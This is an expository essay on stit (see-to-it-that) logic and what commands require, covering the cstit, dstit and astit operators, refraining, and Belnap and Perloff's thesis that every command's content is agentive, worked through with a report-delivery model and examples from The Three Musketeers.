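# The agentive content of commands in see-to-it-that (stit) logic

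## Orders, their content, and choices among possible futures

Stit logic is a formal theory of agency, of what it is for someone to do something. Its name comes from the phrase "sees to it that", and its basic sentences have the form "a sees to it that p", where a names an agent and p can be any sentence. Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff gave the theory its name and much of its present shape in papers from 1988 onwards, and logicians have since applied it to obligation, ability and responsibility. Commands were among its first subjects, because logicians can use it to write down exactly what a command requires.

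At two in the afternoon, a manager sends an assistant, a, the order "Have the report delivered by five." Let p stand for "the report is delivered by five". The order can be read as requiring only p, however it comes about, or as requiring that a see to it that p. Usually nobody needs to choose between these readings, because a writes and delivers the report, which satisfies both. But suppose a goes home ill without doing anything about the report, and a colleague who happens to know of the deadline writes it and delivers it at four. Then p is true, but it would be odd to say that a saw to it.

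### Content, force and satisfaction

Philosophers of language distinguish an utterance's content, what it is about, from its force, what the speaker does with that content. In a stock example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" share the proposition that the door is shut. A speaker uses the first to ask whether the proposition is true, the second to command that someone make it true, and the third to assert it. The entry borrows Erik Stenius's 1967 comparison of a proposition to a chemical radical, a group of atoms that cannot normally exist alone. Similarly, a speaker can use a proposition to make a move in a conversation only by putting it forward with some force.

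In this illustration, the content of "Shut the door!" is a state of affairs that doesn't include the person who is to shut it. The example therefore uses the first reading of the manager's order, without argument. Some later semantic accounts keep the addressee in the content. The same entry describes proposals on which an imperative sentence expresses a property, which goes onto the addressee's "to do list" once the addressee accepts it. Roberts (2023), in *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, likewise makes the content a *de se* property, roughly one that people would ascribe to themselves in the first person, as in "I deliver the report".

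The same content can be expressed with different force. The manager's sentence could be advice from a friend or a plea from a client. The wording is also a poor guide to the content. Condoravdi and Lauer, in *Imperatives*, give the example of a lecturer who tells a class, "The assignment must be in my mailbox by noon." The sentence doesn't mention the students, yet it puts them under an obligation. So checking whether a sentence contains a verb of action doesn't settle what an order requires.

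Most philosophers agree that orders are neither true nor false, so a logic of orders needs a substitute for truth. Vranas (2010), in *Imperatives, Logic of*, names two candidates, bindingness and satisfaction. An order is binding if there is an undefeated reason to do what it says. It is satisfied if what it prescribes comes about, and violated otherwise. Only satisfaction matters to content, since specifying an order's content means saying which courses of events satisfy it.

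On Vranas's account, a conditional order can be neither satisfied nor violated. If the manager had written "If the client calls, have the report delivered by five" and the client never called, the order would be "avoided". Vranas therefore represents an order by a pair of incompatible propositions, one for satisfaction and one for violation. The manager's actual order has no condition, so it is violated if it is not satisfied, and a single sentence can represent its content.

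Vranas sees no need to distinguish satisfying an order from obeying it. If a never opened the message but delivered the report by five anyway, out of habit, whether a satisfied the order depends on which order the words expressed. They could express an order that a satisfies by delivering the report for any reason, or one that a satisfies only by delivering it because of the order. The answer to the question about p and seeing to it that p also depends on which content the words express.

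In *On the Logic of Imperatives* (1939), Hofstadter and McKinsey divided imperatives into directives, which indicate the agent who is to carry them out ("Henry, don't forget to stop at the grocery!"), and fiats, which do not ("Let there be light!"). They suggested marking a directive by writing the agent's name in square brackets before the corresponding fiat. They developed a logic only for fiats, however, and admitted that this left out topics of great interest. Vranas makes a closely related distinction between personal prescriptions, which are satisfied only if somebody acts, and impersonal ones. "Someone turn off the light" is personal, while "Let there be no light in the room" is impersonal because a power failure would satisfy it. Some writers deny that there are any fiats, and Belnap and Perloff's restricted complement thesis, which holds that commands take only agentive content,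 is in line with that view.

### From *facere esse* to "sees to it that"

The idea that doing something always means making a state of affairs hold goes back to Anselm of Canterbury (1033–1109). In his notes on the Latin verb *facere* ("to do" or "to make"), he reduced every case of doing to either *facere esse*, making something be so, or *facere non esse*, making something not be so. Negating each of these gives two more forms, not making it so and not making it not so. Segerberg showed in *Getting Started* that the four forms make up a traditional square of opposition if we assume the axiom that nobody both makes p so and makes p not so.

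Anselm also noticed that people can do things through others. *Anselm's Logic of Agency* (Uckelman 2007) lists the six ways in which, on his account, someone may "cause to be dead". One is to kill directly, but common speech also ascribes the death to someone who fails to prevent it, supplies the killer with weapons, leaves the victim unarmed, disarms the victim, or does not disarm the killer. Anselm reserved the proper sense of the words for the direct case and treated the rest as loose usage that a theory ought to explain. By that standard, an assistant who has a contractor deliver a report has delivered it only in the loose sense.

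Modern logicians came back to the idea from law and ethics. To define what it is for one party to have a right against another, Stig Kanger proposed formulas in 1957 in which "ought" governs a clause about what an agent brings about. *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap 1991) quotes the clause as "Y sees to it that F(X, Y)". According to Segerberg, Kanger wrote "causes that" in 1957 and changed it to "sees to it that" in 1968, though Kanger seems to have regarded the two phrases as equivalent. Such a clause allows a negation to go in more than one place. In Kanger's scheme, a manager has a *claim* against the assistant if the assistant shall see to it that the report arrives. The manager has only an *immunity* if the assistant shall not see to it that the report fails to arrive. An assistant who sits idle while the post office loses the report may have respected the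 immunity but failed to meet the claim.

From 1963, Georg Henrik von Wright, whom Segerberg calls the father of the logic of action if it has one, took a different approach, treating action as interference with the course of nature. An action therefore involves the state before it, the state after it, and the state that would have resulted had nobody interfered. Segerberg tried to build a formal semantics on this idea but had trouble accounting for causes. If p becomes true after an agent acts, and would have stayed false had everybody been passive, it doesn't follow that the agent made p true, since somebody else may have done so, as in the case of the ill assistant's colleague.

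Brian Chellas's *The Logical Form of Imperatives* (1969), a doctoral dissertation written under Dana Scott, gave the first explicit semantics for a "sees to it that" operator, as Segerberg, Belnap and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* all note. Chellas needed the operator to analyse commands and used it only inside them, but did not require every command to contain it. *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency* (Chellas 1992) restates the operator's truth condition. At a given time, some possible histories are "instigative alternatives" to the actual one for agent a, meaning that they are under a's control or responsive to what a does. They all share the actual history's past. The sentence "a sees to it that p" is true if p is true at that time in every one of these alternatives.

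Belnap objected that nobody had explained the relation on which this rule and several others from the 1970s rest, in which one history is "responsive to" an agent's action in another. Belnap and Perloff replaced that relation with choice, grouping two histories together for an agent at a moment if the same choice leaves both open. Lennart Åqvist had already suggested in the 1970s that agency be understood through trees like those of game theory, and Belnap credits Franz von Kutschera's 1986 work with nearly all the essential ideas. The immediate stimulus was Charles Hamblin's 1987 book on imperatives, which Belnap had been discussing with colleagues. Chellas answered that Belnap and Perloff's operator can itself be defined with relations between histories, so their theory departs less from earlier work than they thought. This is correct as a point of logic, but Belnap's objection about intelligibility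 still stands, because we can check against an example whether the same choice leaves two histories open, while it is hard to check whether one history is "responsive to" an action in another.

Belnap also wanted an operator on sentences because he thought Donald Davidson's theory, the leading philosophy of action at the time, was incomplete. Davidson treated actions as events, which worked well for simple sentences such as "Jones buttered the toast". Belnap objected that this left out half of the task, explaining how the meaning of "Mary demanded that Jones butter the toast" or "Jones, butter the toast!" depends on the meaning of that simple sentence. Refraining and prohibiting also require something to negate, and events, unlike sentences, have no negations.

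### A tree of possible futures

The semantics treats the past as fixed and the future as open. Its basic elements are **moments**. A moment is a complete state of the world at a point in one possible course of events, not a clock time. The relation of earlier to later arranges moments in a tree that branches only towards the future. For example, several different afternoons could follow a moment at two o'clock in the manager's office, but only one morning leads up to it.

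A **history** is one complete branch of the tree, a possible course of events from beginning to end. Formally, it is a maximal set of moments in which one of any two moments is earlier than the other. Many histories run through the same moment. If m is the moment at two o'clock, the set of histories through m contains every way things could still go from there.

"The report will be delivered by five" has no definite truth value at m alone, since it comes true on some histories through m and not on others. Following Richmond Thomason, Belnap therefore takes truth to be relative to a **moment-history pair**, written m/h. The sentence is true at m/h if the report arrives by five on h. A sentence about the past or present, such as "The manager has sent the order", has the same truth value at m on every history through m. *Logics of agency* (2018), a set of lecture slides from the EASSS summer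 school, gives compact versions of these definitions and those that follow.

Truth at a pair makes it possible to define what is no longer open. A sentence p is **settled** at m, written □p, if p is true at m/h for every history h through m:

□p is true at m/h if and only if p is true at m/h′ for every history h′ that passes through m.

At two o'clock it is settled that the manager has sent the order, and it may also be settled that the sun will set that evening. The order has a point only because it is not settled whether the report will arrive.

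A deadline such as "by five" requires comparing different histories at the same clock time, but moments on different branches are neither earlier nor later than one another. Belnap therefore adds the assumption that moments can be sorted across histories into **instants**, so that each instant contains exactly one moment from each history and the order of instants is the same on every history. Five o'clock is one such instant. Chellas prefers to start with a single line of clock times and treat a history as a function that assigns a state of affairs to each time. According to Chellas, restating Belnap and Perloff's theory in those terms does not change which stit sentences are valid.

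### Choices and the conditions on them

For each agent a and moment m, a's possible choices partition the histories through m. Each **choice** is a set of histories, and every history through m belongs to exactly one choice. When a chooses, a rules out all the histories in the other choices. Usually more than one history remains, and a's choice does not determine which of them comes about. For example, choosing to write the report this afternoon excludes every history in which a does not write it then, but leaves open whether it rains.

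The definition allows a partition with only one member, containing all the histories through m. An agent in that position has a **vacuous choice**, which Chellas calls a Hobson's choice. Belnap suggests that most people may be in this position most of the time, and that anyone asleep certainly is. The theory can therefore assign every agent a set of choices at every moment without implying that everyone is always deciding something.

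Two conditions restrict the choices. The first, **no choice between undivided histories**, requires any two histories that are undivided at m to lie in the same choice. Two histories are undivided at m if they pass through m and also share some later moment. Suppose a writes the report at two o'clock on two histories that divide only at four, when the courier's van starts on one and stalls on the other. At two, a cannot choose one of these histories over the other, because nothing yet distinguishes them. The condition also implies that every later moment lies within exactly one of the choices a had at m, so by then it is settled which choice a made.

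The second condition concerns several agents at once. Belnap calls it "Something Happens", and the usual name is now **independence of agents**. Pick any one of the choices open to each agent at m. However one picks, at least one history must lie in all of the chosen sets:

If X is any choice open to a at m, and Y is any choice open to b at m, then some history belongs to both X and Y.

The same holds for any number of agents. Under this condition, no agent's choice can take away a choice that another agent has at the same moment. The condition does not restrict effects on later choices, so a's choice at two o'clock may change what b can choose at three. Chellas thought that the condition should be reconsidered and perhaps dropped because of what it implies about one agent's seeing to it that another agent sees to something.

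### The report as a model

These parts are enough to model the manager's order. At moment m, two o'clock, a can choose to write the report, pass the job on to a contractor b, or do nothing, while b can choose to work that afternoon or idle. Independence requires every combination of these choices to be possible, so the model needs at least six histories, and it has exactly six, h1 to h6. The report arrives by five if a writes it, whatever b does, or if a passes the job on and b works. Otherwise it does not arrive. If a does nothing, b has no instructions, so any work b does is on something else.

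| | b works | b idles |
|---|---|---|
| **a writes the report** | h1: p | h2: p |
| **a passes it on** | h3: p | h4: not p |
| **a does nothing** | h5: not p | h6: not p |

The table represents a single moment. Each row is one of a's choices, so a's partition is {h1, h2}, {h3, h4}, {h5, h6}. Each column is one of b's choices, so b's partition is {h1, h3, h5}, {h2, h4, h6}. Belnap draws moments with two agents in the same way, and the resemblance to the tables of game theory is deliberate. The EASSS slides turn the prisoner's dilemma into a moment with four histories, one for each pair of moves. The table for the report shows what can happen and what each agent can choose, but unlike a game, it has no payoffs to represent what anyone wants.

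Independence excludes empty cells. If h4 were missing and a passed the job on, the only remaining history would be one in which b works, so a's choice would take away b's option of idling at that same instant. The other condition holds because all six histories divide at m and no two of them share a later moment. This example has no van that might stall at four, so b alone settles whatever a's choice leaves open.

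The model's timing is its least realistic feature, because b decides how to spend the afternoon without waiting to hear from a. An actual contractor would decide after hearing from a, and a tree for that case would put b's choice at a later moment than a's.

Since p is true on h1, h2 and h3 and false on the rest, neither p nor its negation is settled at m. If the content of the order is p, those three histories satisfy it and the other three violate it. If the content is that a see to it that p, h3 does not satisfy it. The report arrives on h3, but h3 lies in the same choice of a's as h4, where it doesn't arrive, and the two differ at two o'clock only in whether b works.

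## Three definitions of seeing to it that something holds

On h3 the report arrives, but a did not see to it, because a's choice did not guarantee that it would arrive. All three standard definitions of "sees to it that" require a choice that guarantees the outcome. They differ over whether the outcome must have been avoidable and whether the agent makes the choice at the present moment or an earlier one.

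### Guaranteeing an outcome now

**Chellas stit**, or cstit, is the simplest. It has only a **positive condition**, which is that the agent's present choice guarantees the outcome:

[a cstit: p] is true at m/h if and only if p is true at m/h′ for every history h′ that belongs to the same choice as h for agent a at moment m.

The name is slightly misleading because, as the EASSS slides point out, this is not the operator Chellas defined in 1969. Translated into the language of choices, his operator refers to the choice the agent made at the immediately preceding moment, so it requires discrete time.

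**Deliberative stit**, or dstit, adds the **negative condition** that the outcome could have failed. Horty and Belnap's *The deliberative stit* (1995) made it a subject of study in its own right, though according to Belnap, von Kutschera already had its semantics in 1986.

[a dstit: p] is true at m/h if and only if
(positive) p is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the same choice for a at m as h, and
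(negative) p is false at m/h″ for some history h″ through m.

Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, give two equivalences that let us define either operator from the other with the help of □:

[a dstit: p] ↔ [a cstit: p] ∧ ¬□p
[a cstit: p] ↔ [a dstit: p] ∨ □p

The table applies both definitions to the six histories of the report model. As before, p is "the report is delivered by five". The sentence s is "The manager has sent the order", which is settled at two o'clock.

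| History | a's choice | p | [a cstit: p] | [a dstit: p] | [a cstit: s] | [a dstit: s] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | writes | true | true | true | true | false |
| h2 | writes | true | true | true | true | false |
| h3 | passes it on | true | false | false | true | false |
| h4 | passes it on | false | false | false | true | false |
| h5 | does nothing | false | false | false | true | false |
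| h6 | does nothing | false | false | false | true | false |

On h1, a's choice is {h1, h2}. The positive condition holds because p is true on both histories, and the negative condition holds because p is false on h4. On h3 the positive condition fails because a's choice there includes h4. The two operators agree about p on every history, as they must for any sentence that is not settled. They disagree about s. In the cstit sense, a sees to it that the manager has sent the order, even if a does nothing, because the manager has sent it on every history that a's choices leave open.

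The contractor b doesn't see to it that p on any history, in either sense. If b works, h5 is still possible, and if b idles, h4 and h6 are possible. So on h3, where the report arrives because a passed the job on and b worked, neither alone has seen to it that p, but they have done so jointly.

### Having guaranteed an outcome earlier

Managers usually judge afterwards whether somebody has carried out an order. At five o'clock, the question is whether some choice that a made during the afternoon guaranteed the report. **Achievement stit**, or astit, is Belnap and Perloff's original operator and is about choices of this kind. Belnap and Perloff (1993), in *In the realm of agents*, state it as follows, with minor changes of wording:

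[a astit: p] is true at m/h if and only if some moment w earlier than m meets two conditions. The positive condition is that p is settled true at every moment that belongs to the same instant as m and lies in the same choice for a at w as m does. The negative condition is that there is at least one moment later than w, belonging to the same instant as m, at which p is not settled true.

They call w the **witness** and the moment in the negative condition a **counter**. The definition requires instants, unlike those of cstit and dstit.

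Suppose a needs an hour to write the report. At two o'clock, moment w1, a can either start at once, in which case the report arrives in good time, or put it off. If a puts it off, a power cut may end all work for the day. If the power stays on, a has another choice at four o'clock, moment w2, between writing the report and going home. Let q be "The report has arrived". There are four possible moments at five o'clock:

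| Moment | What happened | q | [a astit: q] | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | a started at two | true | true | w1 |
| m2 | a put it off, then wrote it at four | true | true | w2 |
| m3 | a put it off, then went home | false | false | none |
| m4 | a put it off, then the power failed | false | false | none |

At m1 the witness is w1, since a's choice to start at once guaranteed q and m3 is a counter. At m2 the witness is w2, where a chose to write and could have gone home instead. It can't be w1, because putting the report off left m3 and m4 open as well.

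Chellas proved that a true astit sentence never has more than one witness. If there were two, one earlier than the other, the earlier choice would guarantee p, and every history through the later moment would lie within that choice. So p could no longer fail after the later moment, which would therefore have no counter and not be a witness. The same argument shows that if two agents both see to it that p, they have the same witness. Chellas found the uniqueness of witnesses a little disquieting, since it seems to mean that not even the agent can overturn a choice once made. But a choice is a witness only if it already guarantees the outcome. If a can still change course, the witness comes later, as it does at m2.

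### What follows from seeing to something

The following table compares the logics of the three operators. The entries for astit assume that a witness is always a single moment.

| Principle | cstit | dstit | astit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success: if a sees to it that p, then p | yes | yes | yes |
| Replacement: if p and q are logically equivalent, a sees to it that p just when a sees to it that q | yes | yes | yes |
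| Combining: if a sees to it that p and a sees to it that q, then a sees to it that p ∧ q | yes | yes | yes |
| Iteration: if a sees to it that p, then a sees to it that a sees to it that p | yes | yes | yes |
| Splitting: if a sees to it that p ∧ q, then a sees to it that p | yes | no | no |
| Logical truths | every agent sees to them | no agent sees to them | no agent sees to them |

Combining two astit claims into one about their conjunction takes some proof, since the conjuncts may have different witnesses. Suppose agent a guaranteed p at two o'clock and q at four. By four, p could no longer fail, so a's choice at four guaranteed both. The conjunction could still have failed at four, because q could have. The later witness is therefore also a witness for the conjunction.

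Together, success and iteration make [a stit: p] equivalent to [a stit: [a stit: p]]. Belnap and Perloff call a sentence **agentive** for a if it is equivalent to the claim that a sees to it that the sentence is true, so [a stit: p] is agentive for a whatever p is.

In the cstit sense, every agent, even one who is asleep, sees to every logical truth and to everything else that is settled. The negative condition in dstit and astit rules this out for logical truths, because they could never have failed.

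The negative condition also affects what follows from seeing to something. In Belnap's example, someone who sees to it that an injured man is bandaged need not have seen to it that there is an injured man, although the first state of affairs logically implies the second. Suppose a passer-by, a, finds an injured man at a moment with two histories. On one history a bandages him, and on the other a walks on. The conjunction "there is an injured man and he is bandaged" is true only on the first history, so by bandaging him a sees to it, in the dstit sense, that the conjunction is true. But the man is injured on both histories, so a doesn't see to it that there is an injured man. Astit gives the same result when we evaluate these sentences a little later, with the moment of choice as witness. Neither operator is therefore **closed under logical consequence**, so an agent can see to something without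 seeing to everything that follows from it. Cstit is closed, so in the cstit sense a does see to it that there is an injured man.

Chellas replied that the example depends on a misreading of the English. On the natural reading, there is an injured man and the agent a sees to it that the man is bandaged, so the injury is not part of what a sees to. This is plausible for the English sentence, but it doesn't affect the formal result, which needs only a conjunction with one settled part. The Ruhr-Universität Bochum course notes *Seeing to it that* give a countermodel using only such a conjunction, with p true on both histories and q on only one.

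Chellas also offered an example that favours closure. If I see to it that Alphonse is in Alabama and Betty buys a brick, then surely I see to it that Alphonse is in Alabama. We naturally suppose that both conjuncts were open when I chose, and in that case dstit and astit also give this result. Splitting fails only for a conjunct that was already settled. Even then the agent sees to at least one of the conjuncts, because a conjunction can't be false unless one of its conjuncts is. So Chellas and Belnap disagree only about consequences that the agent could not have prevented, and Belnap seems to be right about those.

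A related question is whether an agent who sees to it that p, and sees to it that if p then q, thereby sees to it that q. For dstit the answer is yes. The agent's choice guarantees q, and q could have failed, since the conditional could have failed only if p were true and q false. For astit, Belnap reports, Anil Gupta noticed that the answer depends on which witness comes first. Suppose a wants to cross by ferry, but a storm may keep it in harbour. At two o'clock a could board and risk a cancellation, but waits on the quay, knowing that nobody may board once the crossing is cancelled. The storm passes, a boards, and at five the ferry is at sea. By waiting, a saw to it that if a is aboard, the ferry is sailing, and by boarding later, a saw to it that a is aboard. But a didn't see to it that the ferry is sailing, since only the weather decided that. The inference would have held if the witness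 for being aboard had come no later than the witness for the conditional.

### Not doing, preventing and refraining

Anselm already separated making something not so from not making it so. Stit logic adds a third possibility:

- [a stit: ¬p]: a sees to it that p is false.
- ¬[a stit: p]: a does not see to it that p.
- [a stit: ¬[a stit: p]]: a sees to it that a does not see to it that p, which is how Belnap and Perloff define **refraining**.

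In the report model, on h5 and h6, where a does nothing, a sees to it in the dstit sense that the report does not arrive. On h3 and h4, where a passes the job on, a's choice leaves open whether the report arrives, so a doesn't prevent it. But on all four histories a refrains from seeing to it that the report arrives, because a could have guaranteed its arrival by writing it and made a choice that didn't guarantee it. The report still arrives on h3, so an agent can refrain from seeing to a result that comes about anyway.

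The contractor's case is different. On every history b does not see to it that the report arrives, but b never refrains from it either, since neither of b's choices would have guaranteed it. The Bochum notes state a theorem about dstit that covers both cases. With ◇ for "true on at least one history through the moment", it equates refraining with not doing what one could have done:

[a dstit: ¬[a dstit: p]] ↔ ¬[a dstit: p] ∧ ◇[a dstit: p]

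It follows that an agent can see to something at a given moment just when the agent can refrain from it, a principle the notes call Aristotelian. If we define refraining with cstit, it becomes the same as not doing, because whenever a does not see to it that p in the cstit sense, a sees to it that a does not see to it that p. For example, a student who spends the afternoon slacking would be refraining from making it rain.

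With astit, an agent can have had a relevant choice and still neither see to something nor refrain from seeing to it. At m3, a went home at four and so refrained from seeing to it that the report arrived. At m4, where the power failed, a neither saw to it nor refrained. The only real choice a made on that history was to put the report off, which left open m2, where a does see to it. Such an agent has perhaps been negligent, but hasn't settled on not doing the job. For the same reason, Belnap denies that everyone who sees to something could have made sure of not seeing to it by choosing differently at the witness. The alternative may only have put the outcome at risk, as a's alternative at two o'clock would have done.

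Belnap and Perloff use refraining to treat prohibitions as orders to do something. When d'Artagnan's father says of the horse "Never sell him", they take the content to be that d'Artagnan refrains from selling the horse, not just that he does not sell it.

### Refraining from refraining, and busy choosers

For dstit, if a refrains from refraining from seeing to it that p, then a sees to it that p. By the equivalence above, a refrains from refraining if a does not refrain but could have. If a could have refrained, a could also have seen to it that p, so the only way for a not to refrain is to see to it that p. The converse also holds, so the two are equivalent.

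For astit, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing unless some agent makes an infinite series of non-vacuous choices between two given moments. Belnap calls such an agent a **busy chooser**. Xu (1994), in *Doing and refraining from refraining*, proved that in every structure with a busy chooser, neither doing nor refraining from refraining implies the other. Belnap drew a counterexample to the equivalence but admitted that he did not understand it intuitively.

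Belnap gives an everyday example of a busy chooser, a runner who finishes a mile in exactly ten minutes. Along the way the runner could have dropped out at any of infinitely many moments, none of which was the last. No single choice guaranteed the result, since after each one the runner could still have stopped. If a witness must be a single moment, the runner did not see to it that the mile took ten minutes, which is absurd. The same problem would arise for an assistant who could stop writing at any moment until the report is finished.

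Belnap's remedy is to let a chain of earlier moments be the witness. The agent's choices along the chain must together guarantee the outcome, and the outcome must still be able to fail at every moment in the chain. The remedy is unnecessary when the agent has finitely many chances to stop, because the last real choice can be the witness by itself. Belnap and Perloff assume in their 1993 paper that there are no busy choosers, but only to simplify the exposition.

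### Chellas's objections

Most of Chellas's 1992 objections to Belnap and Perloff's operator concern the negative condition, though he also objected to what the theory implies when one agent sees to it that another sees to something. He accepted that people who say somebody saw to something may imply that it could have failed, but denied that this is part of what the words mean. He suggested that it might be better to leave the condition out of the operator and state in a separate clause that the outcome was not settled. This is how dstit is built from cstit. For present choices, a language with □ can express both operators, so the dispute is over which one should be read as "sees to it that".

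Chellas took a middle position on logical truths, rejecting both his own earlier view that every agent sees to them and Belnap and Perloff's view that no agent does. He held that an agent who sees to something also sees to whatever follows from it, including that 0 = 0, as "a sort of trivial pursuit", but that an agent who sees to nothing does not see to logical truths either. None of the three operators works this way. Chellas admitted he had no strong argument for closure under consequence except that its English versions sound right, and the case of the bandaged man is some evidence that they do not always sound right.

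A more original objection concerns sentences about the past. It sounds odd to say that John sees to it now that Joan took out the trash yesterday. Chellas showed that astit makes this harmless in simple cases. If time advances in days, the sentence is equivalent to saying that yesterday John saw to it that Joan took out the trash. But the equivalence fails if we replace "yesterday" with "at some time in the past". Suppose that an agent a calls a courier at two o'clock. The courier will come at three on one history and at four on another, and would not have come without the call. At five, a has seen to it that the courier has come. Yet there was no earlier time at which a saw to it that the courier was coming at that time, because the call did not determine the hour. Chellas regarded this as an "extraordinary problem" for the theory. Chain witnesses do not remove it, since a chain may consist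 of a single moment. He proposed instead to require that witnesses extend to just before the moment of evaluation.

For orders, at least, this result looks like a merit of astit. An order with a deadline has the form that troubled Chellas. "Have the report delivered by five" requires that at five the report has arrived at some unspecified earlier time. An assistant who hands the report to a reliable courier without knowing when it will arrive has still seen to that. The proposed restriction would also require the outcome to remain open until just before five, so an assistant who got the report delivered at three would, strangely, not count at five as having seen to it that the report has arrived.

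### Reasons for choosing one definition over another

Logicians who want to prove general results tend to start with cstit, because for each agent it obeys the axioms of S5, one of the best-understood systems of modal logic. Balbiani and colleagues need to add only axioms for □ and for the independence of agents, and with at least two agents even □ becomes definable. They also determined how hard it is to compute whether a formula without tenses can be true. The problem is NP-complete with one agent, like the corresponding problem for ordinary propositional logic, but NEXPTIME-complete, and therefore much harder, with two or more. These results also hold for dstit, so although cstit is more convenient for proofs, this problem is no easier for it in terms of these complexity classes.

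Müller (2014), in *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action*, observed that dstit had come to play a larger role than astit. He suggested that this was partly because dstit has a simpler logic and partly because it is useful in debates about free will, where libertarians hold that people act freely only if events outside their control have not already settled the outcome. Dstit's negative condition expresses this requirement, and dstit also gives a definite account of refraining. Cstit by itself is a poor choice for either purpose. It would also be a poor choice for commands, since an agent ordered to bring about something already settled would comply by doing anything at all.

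The choice between dstit and astit depends on when we ask whether the agent sees to it that something holds. The assistant who puts the report off at two and writes it at four refrains at two, in the dstit sense, from seeing to it that the report will arrive by five. At five, the same assistant has seen to it in the astit sense. Both descriptions are correct, but a manager who set only a deadline has no complaint, because the order allowed the assistant to decide when to make the choice that guaranteed the report.

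## The claim that the content of every command is an action of the addressee

Both descriptions of the assistant who puts off the report assume that the manager ordered a to see to the delivery, and not just that the report should arrive. Belnap and Perloff hold that every command orders its addressee to see to something. Perloff's paper "Stit and the Imperative" (1995) is on this subject, as is the chapter of the same title in *Facing the future* (Belnap, Perloff and Xu 2001). Žarnić (2011), in *Dynamic Models in Imperative Logic*, quotes the book's statement that "the content of every imperative is agentive", whatever force a speaker gives it.

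### The argument premise by premise

Belnap sets out the argument as a series of theses, which he and Perloff first defended in 1988:

- Stit complement thesis: any sentence Q can follow "sees to it that". The result is grammatical and meaningful, though it may be silly.
- Agentiveness thesis: [a stit: Q] is agentive for a, whatever Q is.
- Paraphrase thesis: Q is agentive for a if and only if [a stit: Q] is a paraphrase of it.
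- Restricted complement thesis: the content of an imperative must be agentive, even when it appears not to be.
- Normal form thesis: "nothing except confusion is lost" if we take the contents of imperatives to be all and only stit sentences.

Belnap illustrates the complement thesis with two sentences about Ophelia. In "Ophelia saw to it that she got herself to a nunnery", the words after "that" already report something Ophelia does, so "saw to it that" adds nothing. In "Ophelia saw to it that she had flowers in her hair", the phrase adds that Ophelia was responsible, since somebody else could have put the flowers there.

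The normal form thesis follows from the other theses. Suppose Q is the content of an order to a. By the restricted complement thesis, Q is agentive for a, so by the paraphrase thesis it is equivalent to [a stit: Q], and we can write the content in that form. The complement and agentiveness theses guarantee that putting any sentence after "sees to it that" produces an agentive sentence, so a content written this way is always of the kind an order requires.

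Under the formal definitions, the paraphrase thesis makes contradictions agentive for everyone, because a contradiction and the statement that a given agent sees to it are both false on every history, and so equivalent. This is harmless, since an order with contradictory content is merely one that nobody can satisfy. Cstit causes more trouble, because it would make every settled truth, such as "The manager has sent the order", agentive for the assistant. The thesis therefore needs dstit or astit to exclude anything of interest.

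Most of the weight falls on the restricted complement thesis. Belnap extends it to obligations, abilities, promises, requests, invitations, plans and intentions, and supports it largely by showing which confusions it removes. For example, can we combine two orders to the same person into one? Belnap leaves the reader to work out whether [a stit: P] ∧ [a stit: Q] is equivalent to either of these:

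[a stit: P ∧ Q]
[a stit: [a stit: P] ∧ [a stit: Q]]

The principles in the last section answer both questions. The conjunction is equivalent to the longer formula. If a sees to P and sees to Q, then by iteration a sees to it that a does each, and by combining, a sees to it that a does both. The converse follows from success. So doing two things is itself something a does, and two orders to a can always be combined into one possible order. But the conjunction is not equivalent to [a stit: P ∧ Q] in the dstit or astit sense. If the lights are already off for the night, a caretaker can satisfy the order "See to it that the lights are off and the door is locked" by locking the door, but cannot satisfy a separate order to see to it that the lights are off.

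A disjunction of agentive sentences need not be agentive. If a is able to vote, then a either votes or refrains from voting, whatever a chooses. The disjunction is therefore settled, and a cannot see to it in the dstit sense. This result seems right for commands, because somebody who says "Vote or refrain from voting" has not told anyone to do anything.

Belnap gives an example to show that the negation of an agentive sentence need not be agentive. You did not see to it that the sickle moon hung high last night, but you did not see to it that you didn't, either. If the content of every command must be agentive, simply negating what a prohibition forbids does not give the prohibition's content.

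### An appointment and a horse

Belnap and Perloff take two of their examples from Alexandre Dumas's novel *The Three Musketeers*. In the first, Madame Bonacieux writes to d'Artagnan, "Be in Saint-Cloud at ten o'clock tomorrow night". The sentence has no action verb. Its content seems to be p, "d'Artagnan is in Saint-Cloud at ten", which describes only where he is.

The paraphrase test shows that p is not agentive. The Cardinal's guards could seize d'Artagnan and carry him to Saint-Cloud, and he would then be there at ten without having seen to it. So p is not equivalent to [d'Artagnan stit: p], and by the restricted complement thesis p can't be the letter's content. Belnap and Perloff instead take the content to be the stit sentence. If the letter had said "Ride to Saint-Cloud", adding "see to it that" would have made no difference, because "d'Artagnan rides to Saint-Cloud" is already agentive.

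They call the stit sentence a helpful normal form, not an analysis. They claim only that it gives the correct content, so they need not claim that the letter has hidden words in it or that "sees to it that" explains what acting is.

One could object that this is not the correct content, since Madame Bonacieux wants d'Artagnan to be there and may not care how he arrives. The natural reply is that what would please her differs from what she has told him to do. If the guards had carried him there, he could hardly say that he had done as she asked. But this reply assumes that compliance is something the addressee does. Someone who takes the content to be p may not accept that assumption, so the example makes the thesis attractive but does not prove it.

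In the second example, d'Artagnan's father gives him an order about an old yellow horse, "Never sell him". Belnap and Perloff take the content of this order to be that d'Artagnan refrains from selling the horse. Let s be "the horse is sold" and q be "d'Artagnan sells the horse". At a given moment, the content could be that d'Artagnan prevents any sale, that he does not sell the horse, or that he refrains from selling it. The table evaluates these three candidates in the dstit sense. In the first three situations, a buyer has made an offer that d'Artagnan only has to accept.

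| Situation | Prevents a sale: [d'Artagnan stit: ¬s] | Does not sell: ¬[d'Artagnan stit: q] | Refrains from selling: [d'Artagnan stit: ¬[d'Artagnan stit: q]] |
|---|---|---|---|
| He accepts | false | false | false |
| He declines, and nobody else could sell the horse | true | true | true |
| He declines, but an innkeeper might sell it behind his back | false | true | true |
| He is asleep | false | true | false |

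The father's order not to sell the horse does not require d'Artagnan to prevent every sale, since the father said nothing about stopping others, such as dishonest innkeepers, from selling it. Belnap and Perloff also reject the reading on which d'Artagnan must merely not sell the horse. Not selling is not agentive, since even a dead man does not sell his horse. The remaining reading is that d'Artagnan must refrain from selling it. In the novel, he sells the horse for three crowns when he reaches Paris, which violates the order on all three readings.

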